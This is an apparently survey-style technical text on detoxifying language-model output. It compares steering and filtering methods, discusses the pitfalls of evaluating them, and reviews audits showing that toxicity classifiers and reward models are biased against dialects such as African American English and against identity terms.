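Reductions in toxicity can remain large when a different classifier measures them. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) filtered text with a BERT classifier and evaluated it with Perspective. Their filter drew up to four continuations from a 1.4-billion-parameter model and returned the first that BERT scored below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none qualified. The toxicity probability measured by Perspective fell from 0.44 to 0.05 on non-toxic prompts and from 0.87 to 0.31 on toxic ones. With PPLM on the same model, the probabilities fell only to 0.25 and 0.76. However, both classifiers were trained on online comments, so they probably share some errors.

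### What human raters found

Welbl and colleagues also ran one of the more careful human evaluations in this field. For each version of the model they chose 300 continuations, and at least three people from a pool of 49 rated each one. The raters saw the prompt and judged whether the continuation added to its toxicity, answering "very toxic", "toxic", "not sure" or "not toxic". The researchers discarded the "not sure" answers, counted both toxic answers as 1 and "not toxic" as 0, and averaged the ratings.

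Few continuations from a detoxified model have high scores, so a random sample of 300 would contain almost none. The researchers therefore sampled high-scoring texts at a higher rate and gave them less weight in the average to compensate.

Human raters confirmed that the methods work, since versions with lower average Perspective scores generally had lower average human scores too. But agreement between raters was only moderate. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.49 for texts from the unmodified model. After strong detoxification, raters also often disagreed with the high toxicity scores that Perspective still gave some texts.

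That disagreement is to be expected, because as toxic text becomes rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of what a classifier flags. In the filter example, 49% of the texts that the second classifier flags are toxic before filtering, compared with 9% afterwards. Once a method has removed most of the toxic text, further reductions in the automatic score may mostly reflect fewer false alarms. Welbl and colleagues cut the toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts to 0.01, and they question whether improvements at that level are still meaningful.

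Other human evaluations compared pairs of texts. Liu and colleagues collected 240 pairs for each comparison, with three raters per pair, and found the 10-point advantage for DExperts over GPT-2 described earlier. Lu and colleagues used a similar design for Quark:

| Quark compared with | Quark less toxic | Other method less toxic | Other method's toxicity probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 21% | 7% | 0.520 |
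| GeDi | 15% | 6% | 0.217 |
| DExperts | 14% | 10% | 0.128 |
| DAPT | 12% | 12% | 0.360 |
| PPO | 12% | 12% | 0.044 |

Quark's toxicity probability was 0.035, about a tenth of DAPT's 0.360, yet raters preferred each equally often. As with DExperts, this is partly because raters saw single continuations, whereas toxicity probability depends on the worst of 25. If all prompts were equally risky, 0.14% of Quark's single continuations and 1.8% of DAPT's would be toxic. Nearly all pairs would then contain no toxic text, and rating errors or small differences in tone would decide the result. The tie is therefore weak evidence that the two methods are equally good, but it does suggest that someone reading one reply at a time would rarely notice the difference.

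### What the fluency measures miss

Perplexity figures from different papers are as hard to compare as toxicity scores. Liu and colleagues report 25.45 for GPT-2 Large, and Lu and colleagues report 11.31. Both say they used GPT-2 XL as the reference model, so they must have calculated perplexity differently.

This affects TRACE's argument against reinforcement learning. Weng and colleagues crossed out the perplexities of PPO (14.27) and Quark (12.47) in their table because values far below GPT-2's 25.57 often indicate unnatural repetition. But these perplexities are 26% and 10% higher than the baseline in Lu and colleagues' own paper. Human raters also found Quark more fluent than GPT-2 in 26% of pairs and less fluent in 19%. There is better reason to suspect repetition with DPO, which Weng and colleagues tested themselves and which also lowered entropy.

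Repetition can improve perplexity, so reporting a measure of diversity as well helps reveal the problem. When Pozzobon and colleagues trained DExperts on Goodtriever's data, perplexity fell to 23.11, below the 24.66 of unsteered GPT-2. But the number of distinct three-word sequences, divided by text length, also fell, from 0.85 to 0.66.

Even together, the measures of fluency and diversity miss a lot. A set of 25 polite continuations could score well on both while ignoring the prompt. Counting distinct word sequences also doesn't show whether the texts differ in meaning, since 25 paraphrases of one bland remark can use different words. Few of the detoxification papers measure relevance to the prompt, although relevance fell by about a fifth under DExperts in Shang and colleagues' tests. An average over all text can also hide a loss of quality in one dialect or on one subject.

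### Short texts, old models and confusing labels

The standard test stops after 20 tokens, and Welbl and colleagues found that this sometimes gave too little context to judge toxicity. The cutoff can also split a word and leave a swear word, such as "ass" from "assistant". For their human evaluation, Welbl and colleagues generated longer texts and removed incomplete sentences at the end. Human and automatic scores tended to agree more on these longer texts.

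It would be better to score long texts sentence by sentence and keep the worst score, because a brief insult probably has less effect on the score of a long passage than on that of a short one. In the 1,000-token test of LTLA, Yidou-Weng and colleagues report that toxicity probability fell from 0.226 to 0.006. The unsteered model's 0.226 was lower than the 0.254 for 20-token continuations, even though the texts were about 50 times as long and had many more chances to include an insult.

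The choice of model also limits the results. The most complete comparison uses GPT-2 Large, which dates from 2019 and has had no chat training. Goodtriever consistently reduced toxicity in models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, but those models also only continue text. For a chat model, the important cases are the rare prompts that produce toxic text despite its training, and a random sample of harmless web sentences contains few of them.

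Some results are also easy to misread because of their labels. LTLA's main result on GPT-2 is a fall in toxicity probability from 0.254 to 0.015. The paper calls this measure "average toxicity" in its introduction, "maximum toxicity" in its results and "prob." in an appendix. Only the appendix label is correct, as the matching figures in TRACE's table are toxicity probabilities. A reader who relied on the introduction would think GPT-2's typical output scored 0.254. In the main table, the mislabelled columns give FUDGE an average toxicity of 0.371 and a maximum of 0.302, even though an average can't exceed a maximum. That table also repeats TRACE's mixture of old scores and a new baseline.

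### A fair test

A fair comparison of steering methods would need new runs of all of them. It could work like this:

1. Run every method on the same base models, prompts and sampling settings, and include at least one chat-trained model.
2. Give every method the same computing time per reply, with rejection sampling and best-of-n as baselines.
3. Score all the text with one downloadable classifier whose weights are fixed. Publish the texts, the scores and the date.
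4. Score everything again with a second classifier that no method used for steering or tuning, and that learned from different labels. A large gap between the two results would indicate that a method exploits its own classifier.
5. Have people who don't know which method wrote a text rate a sample from each method, including texts that both classifiers consider harmless.
6. Test both short and long replies, with complete sentences. Report the toxic share of single replies as well as the worst of 25.
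7. Run each method at several strengths, and compare toxicity at equal perplexity and equal relevance to the prompt.

Steps 1 and 3 follow from Pozzobon and colleagues' advice to rescore published texts and to treat scores for unpublished ones as outdated. The researchers also suggest that operators of a continuing benchmark keep a control set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a new model. If the control scores have changed, the operators should rescore every earlier model.

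Step 5 works best with a weighted sample like the one Welbl and colleagues used. Suppose a method generates 10,000 replies and a classifier scores 100 of them above 0.5. Raters judge all 100, plus 200 random replies from the other 9,900. If they find 60 toxic replies in the first group and 2 in the second, the estimated total is $60 + 9{,}900 \times 2/200 = 159$, or 1.6% of replies. The classifier would have missed more than half of these. The estimate of missed replies depends on just two that raters found, so a real study would need a larger sample from the low-scoring group.

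The test also needs enough difficult prompts. The toxicity probability is 0.016 for TRACE with sharpening and 0.015 for LTLA. At the usual 5% significance level, an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small would require about 240,000 independent prompts per method, more than twice as many as RealToxicityPrompts contains. If harder prompts raised the probabilities to 0.30 and 0.25, about 1,250 prompts per method would be enough.

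## When does steering fail or do harm?

Steering can go wrong when the classifier misjudges a text, when the lookahead estimate is inaccurate, or when the chosen definition of toxicity doesn't match what readers object to. Better inference, such as more samples or a larger hidden Markov model, improves only the lookahead estimate. If the classifier wrongly scores a dialect as toxic, even exact conditioning suppresses that dialect as much as the scores imply.

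### How a biased score changes the output

Suppose a base model is equally likely to phrase a remark in standard English or in a dialect, and both versions are equally harmless. The classifier gives the standard version a non-toxic score of 0.9 and the dialect version 0.5. Under exact conditioning, the probability of the standard version is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.5} = 0.64$$

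The dialect version falls from 50% to 36%. More computation can't bring it back, because 36% is the right answer for this classifier.

Other methods can do more damage with the same scores. Best-of-10 returns the dialect version only if all ten drafts use it, which happens 0.1% of the time. Raising the scores to the 30th power, as GeDi does with its guide's estimates, would make the standard version about 45 million times as likely as the dialect one. Good inference leaves the classifier's bias in place but doesn't magnify it. Under exact conditioning, a text with a score of 0.5 keeps at least half its original probability, because $Z$ can't exceed 1.

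A strict cutoff has an all-or-nothing effect. A cutoff of 0.45 would let both versions through and keep them equally likely, while a cutoff of 0.55 would remove the dialect version. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that a widely used classifier, toxic-bert, scored African American English as 1.8 times more toxic than standard American English on average. Ghimire argues that the seemingly neutral cutoff people then choose causes the more worrying harm.

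The base model may already favour standard English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) gave six models the context "But I ain't doing no dishes". Five preferred the continuation "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". If the base model in the example wrote the dialect version only 20% of the time, conditioning would lower that to 12%.

Steering can fail because the definition of toxicity is wrong, even if the classifier applies it correctly. For example, a politely worded stereotype could pass a classifier that applied Perspective's rudeness-based definition perfectly. More labels of the same kind wouldn't help, because the raters would still be judging rudeness.

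### Dialects and identity terms

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, applied DAPT, PPLM, GeDi and a best-of-10 filter to GPT-2 Medium. They measured how well the models predicted three sets of non-toxic tweets: some in white-aligned English, equivalents in African American English, and 1,000 that mentioned minority identities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". (They left out the filter, which doesn't change the model's predictions.)

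All the methods raised perplexity, a measure of how hard text is to predict, proportionally more on tweets in African American English and tweets with identity terms than on white-aligned tweets. With PPLM, it rose by a factor of 2.1 on white-aligned tweets and 4.3 on tweets with identity terms. Perplexity on African American English was about three times that on white-aligned English without steering, and almost 400 times at GeDi's strongest setting in this test.

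A biased classifier alone can't explain increases this large. Even if the classifier gave a harmless 20-token tweet a non-toxic score of 0.01, exact conditioning would raise the tweet's perplexity by at most 26%. Most of the increase must therefore come from methods that steer more strongly than exact conditioning would. Xu and colleagues also attribute some of it to training on online comments and testing on tweets.

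Crowdworkers then compared each method's continuations of 50 prompts in each dialect with continuations from unsteered GPT-2. All four methods reduced toxicity, but more than 80% of the workers found GeDi's text less relevant to the prompt than GPT-2's. They judged GeDi's text more relevant only half as often for African American English prompts as for white-aligned ones. GeDi continued one African American English prompt with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u".

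Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labelled comments. Raters who don't know African American English mistake it for abuse, and many abusive comments target minorities, so classifiers learn to treat words for those groups as signs of toxicity. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review, describes 2019 research in which classifiers trained on such data were up to twice as likely to label tweets in the dialect offensive. It also cites a 2022 finding that raters with more racist beliefs were more likely to call the dialect toxic and less likely to call anti-Black language toxic.

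Welbl and colleagues found similar effects when they trained models on web pages that Perspective had scored as clean. The unfiltered model predicted text about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412 per token. (Loss is the logarithm of perplexity.) Filtering the training data raised the loss more on text about female actors than on text about male actors. Among ethnic groups, loss rose most on text about Hispanic Americans, although the unfiltered model had predicted that text best. Loss also rose more on tweets in African American English than on white-aligned tweets.

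The researchers then used tweets in both dialects as prompts. The table compares the unfiltered model with the most strictly filtered one.

| Measure | Model | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity probability (Perspective) | Unfiltered | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| | Filtered | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Average human rating | Unfiltered | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| | Filtered | 0.02 | 0.04 |

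Perspective measured more toxicity after African American English prompts with both models, but human raters saw no clear difference. Each human figure comes from only 100 samples, so a small difference could have gone undetected. In a separate check, 30.2% of the filtered model's continuations that Perspective scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

A small change in loss doesn't prove that a method is fair. Welbl and colleagues show that if a filter keeps every text with probability at least $\epsilon$, the loss on an $n$-token text rises by at most $-\ln(\epsilon)/n$ per token. Suppose a filter discards 99% of texts that mention a female actor. The loss on a 100-token text rises by at most 0.046 per token, or less than 5% in perplexity, even though such texts have almost disappeared from the output. Counting how often a steered model mentions each group would reveal the drop.

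### Do newer classifiers have the same problem?

Recent audits still find bias, though the amount varies between systems. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight language-model systems and Perspective on 300 social media posts. Each post contained one of three slurs that some members of the targeted group have reclaimed, and at least five people from that group had judged whether the use was reclaimed or derogatory.

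Cohen's kappa measures agreement with the majority judgement, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Across all posts, the systems' scores ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. For the slur against Black people, nearly every system scored below zero. WildGuard, a moderation model, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful.

The test put some systems at a disadvantage. WildGuard, for example, screens requests to chatbots and cannot label text "reclaimed", so the researchers counted any flag as "derogatory". Most of the systems also date from 2024, so newer models may do better. But if a developer used one of these systems to steer text, its errors would affect the steering.

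In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran three guard models on web sentences that mention gender or region. The figures below cover sentences that at least one older filter had flagged.

| Guard model | Transgender | Cisgender | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 38.1% | 21.5% | 30.1% | 19.4% |
| MD-Judge | 48.1% | 33.0% | 43.3% | 31.3% |
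| Qwen3Guard | 68.3% | 43.6% | 56.5% | 42.1% |

The study didn't match the sentences for content, so part of each gap could arise because web pages that mention women or transgender people are more often sexual. In a sample of 500 sentences, two annotators would have kept 91.3% of the guard-flagged text. The sample deliberately included many cases where the systems disagreed, so this figure isn't an ordinary false-alarm rate. The annotators were also deciding whether to remove text from training data, not whether it was toxic.

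Unfamiliar spelling doesn't seem to explain the whole effect. *Not Safe for All* (2026) audited text filters for image generators on five English dialects. One filter had a bias gap of 28 percentage points on harmless Chicano English prompts, while gaps for Indian English were near zero. Adding typos that changed the text by a similar amount didn't reproduce the dialect penalty.

Best-of-n often uses a reward model to choose between replies. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on about 1,800 prompts with preferred and rejected replies, then on versions automatically translated into African American English. The models were on average 4 percentage points less accurate at picking the preferred reply in the translated versions, and all 17 scored the original replies higher than the translated ones.

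On about 2,400 pairs of human-written African American English texts and human translations into mainstream English, six models favoured the mainstream version, nine favoured the African American English version, and two showed no clear preference. Some of the apparent bias in the first test may therefore come from awkward machine translation.

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that language models attach more negative stereotypes to African American English when they compare it directly with a standard English version than when they judge each text alone. A program that asks a model to pick the best of several replies could have the same problem. Scoring each reply separately should reduce it.

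These audits tested classifiers and judges, not steered text, so we don't yet know how much of the bias would reach the output of a method such as TRACE or SConE.

### Implicit toxicity and harmless quotation

Classifiers also often miss hostility that contains no offensive words, and word lists can't catch it. *When to Invoke* (2026) describes implicit hate speech as harm conveyed through coded language, stereotypes or insinuation. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) found that Twitch's automatic moderation flagged only 22% of hateful content at its strictest setting. Determined users can also defeat filters, a threat the same audit considered.

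*Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* tested DExperts on ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minorities that mostly avoid slurs. Perspective scored 98.5% of the continuations below 0.5, compared with 100% on RealToxicityPrompts. The small drop is not very reassuring, because Perspective may have missed hostility expressed without slurs, which the test was meant to find.

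In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) asked members of eight groups to judge ToxiGen posts about their own group, some of them placed in an invented conversation. The toxicity classifier Perspective matched the group's judgement 58.6% of the time. About 40% of the posts were toxic, so a program that called every post harmless would have done about as well.

Steering can still reduce implicit toxicity. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) scored continuations with a classifier trained to detect implicit toxicity. Reward-augmented decoding cut the toxicity probability of Pythia 1B, a small open model, from 0.563 to 0.278, while a word filter cut it only to 0.455. But the prompts came from RealToxicityPrompts, so many of the toxic continuations may have been openly abusive as well.

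The opposite error is removing text that quotes hateful language to argue against it. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested classifiers on hateful statements and on replies that challenged them. Perspective wrongly flagged 20% of the replies and missed 37% of the hateful statements. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 9% and missed 20%. Explaining the difference between using and mentioning a phrase in the prompt reduced the errors.

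Better lookahead can help with quotation. A classifier that judges only the prefix "The claim that immigrants are lazy" detects a stereotype. If the base model nearly always continues with "is false", the true lookahead probability of nontoxic text is high, provided the classifier classifies the finished sentence correctly. TRACE's word weights can't make this correction, because they penalize "lazy" whatever comes next.

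Some judgements of toxicity depend on facts outside the text, such as who is speaking and to whom. In Suvarna and colleagues' tests, o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, correctly judged 69.7% of all posts but only 65.2% of those with a surrounding conversation. *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025) argues that giving a classifier more context doesn't fully solve the problem, because the classifier still treats toxicity as a fixed property of the text. On that view, the definition of toxicity needs to include how an audience receives the text, and estimating the existing score more accurately would not be enough.

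### Replies that drift off topic

A reply can be harmless but still useless. Shang and colleagues tested two steering methods on GPT-2 XL, with random prompts and with the most toxic prompts.

| Prompts | Method | Toxicity probability | Relevance | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Unsteered | 0.584 | 0.506 | 32.6 |
| | GeDi | 0.267 | 0.402 | 73.5 |
| | DExperts | 0.257 | 0.418 | 59.1 |
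| Most toxic | Unsteered | 0.921 | 0.505 | 67.9 |
| | GeDi | 0.516 | 0.394 | 154.7 |
| | DExperts | 0.525 | 0.402 | 134.0 |

Relevance fell by similar amounts on random and difficult prompts. On difficult prompts, however, the toxicity probability was about twice as high, and the text was much less predictable.

Some of the damage would remain even with exact inference, because a hostile prompt may have few non-toxic continuations and the target requires only that a reply be non-toxic. Suppose the base model responds to such a prompt with abuse 98% of the time, a polite and relevant reply 1% of the time, and an abrupt change of subject 1% of the time. Conditioning on a non-toxic reply raises the share of irrelevant replies from 1% to 50%.

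Adding relevance to the target would fix this, but only 1% of drafts would then qualify, so rejection sampling would need 100 drafts on average instead of 50. Xu and colleagues' best-of-10 filter did poorly because GPT-2 rarely wrote a clean continuation of a toxic prompt. In such cases it may be better to decline to answer or to rephrase the prompt, as Shang and colleagues' corrector does.

### When readers disagree

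Even with a perfect classifier, someone has to decide whose judgement counts. Suvarna and colleagues collected six ratings per post, three from members of the group it mentioned and three from other people. The two sets of raters disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Outsiders more often saw harm where members saw none, especially in posts about women, LGBTQ+ people and Jewish people. For posts about Asian people, outsiders more often missed harm that members noticed.

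A single toxicity score doesn't show how much readers disagree. A score of 0.3 could mean that every reader finds a text slightly doubtful, or that 30% of readers are sure it is abusive. This is the main argument for per-user thresholds, such as the sensitivity settings that Coroi tested. Readers who dislike profanity can block it without imposing that choice on everyone else, and a historian can still read abusive letters.

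A user's own threshold protects only that user. Someone who wants to write abuse about a neighbour would choose the loosest setting, and the neighbour has no say. Personal settings also reveal what a user finds upsetting, which is sensitive information. And a threshold can't fix a classifier that ranks texts in the wrong order. If a harmless dialect remark has a toxicity score of 0.5 and a coded insult has 0.4, no threshold can allow the remark and block the insult.

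A reasonable compromise is to let users adjust how rude text can be when only they will read it, while keeping a common minimum standard for threats and attacks on other people. It is still hard to decide who should set that minimum.

The right standard for a person's speech may not suit a language model. For example, Welbl and colleagues argue that a model generally shouldn't produce reclaimed slurs, even when members of a group can use them safely, because it has no identity. They accept that some applications need an exception. Editing a user's own writing is probably one such application, since the words are the user's.

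### What developers can do about it

*Calibration by group* adjusts scores so that they mean the same thing for each dialect. Suppose 100 dialect texts have a non-toxic score of 0.5, and readers who know the dialect judge 90 of them harmless. Raising their score to 0.9 would restore the 50–50 split in the first example. But the ten abusive texts also get a score of 0.9, so rejection sampling would keep nine of them instead of five. The system must also recognise the dialect, which it may do badly in short texts.

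Changing a moderation model's written policy can have a similar effect. Chance and Chang revised the policy given to Google's ShieldGemma to say that reclaimed language doesn't break the rules. The model's average violation score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones, and its F1 for recognising reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64. They attribute the F1 gain to lower scores overall rather than a better ability to distinguish the two uses, but the larger drop for reclaimed uses suggests that ability also improved somewhat.

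*Adjustable strength* replaces $s(x)$ with $s(x)^\beta$ in the target distribution. At $\beta = 0.5$, the dialect version's probability rises from 36% to 43%. The same setting raises the insult's probability in the referee example from 2.2% to 8.9%, so weaker steering protects dialect speakers more but protects the people whom the text insults less. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* proposes a way to find the strength beyond which a flawed score does more harm than good, and reports better results than ordinary best-of-n. Finding that point for toxicity requires trustworthy ratings from the affected groups, since an average over all users could hide harm to those groups. The same method can also raise toxicity, and *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey, describes a system that adjusts toxicity to generate test data.

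*Abstaining* means making no automatic decision when the classifier is unsure. Qwen3Guard has a "controversial" label for text whose safety depends on context or policy. A system could leave such text unchanged, ask the user what they meant or send it to a human moderator. But if the system abstains by refusing to answer, and its classifier gives harmless dialect text middling scores, it will refuse dialect speakers more often.

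Combining judges helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose three classifiers each wrongly flag 20% of harmless dialect texts. If their errors are independent, a majority vote flags 10.4%, but if they all flag the same texts, the rate stays at 20%. *InfAlign* (2024) lists such ensembles among the standard remedies for reward hacking.

Stranisci and colleagues found that MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed fairly closely, with a kappa of 0.60, while Llama Guard agreed less with them, at 0.34 and 0.30. All three flagged mentions of women and transgender people more often, so adding Llama Guard as a third vote would probably keep much of that pattern.

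Adding a judge trained on different people's ratings may help more. Suvarna and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on ratings from members of the groups that the posts mentioned, which raised its accuracy from 64.3% to 75.2%. Accuracy improved for all eight groups, by 5 to 18 percentage points. Training on outsiders' ratings gave 72.3%, and training on the majority of all ratings gave 74.9%. The best two results differ by only about two of the 669 test posts, so most of the benefit may come from including the affected groups at all.
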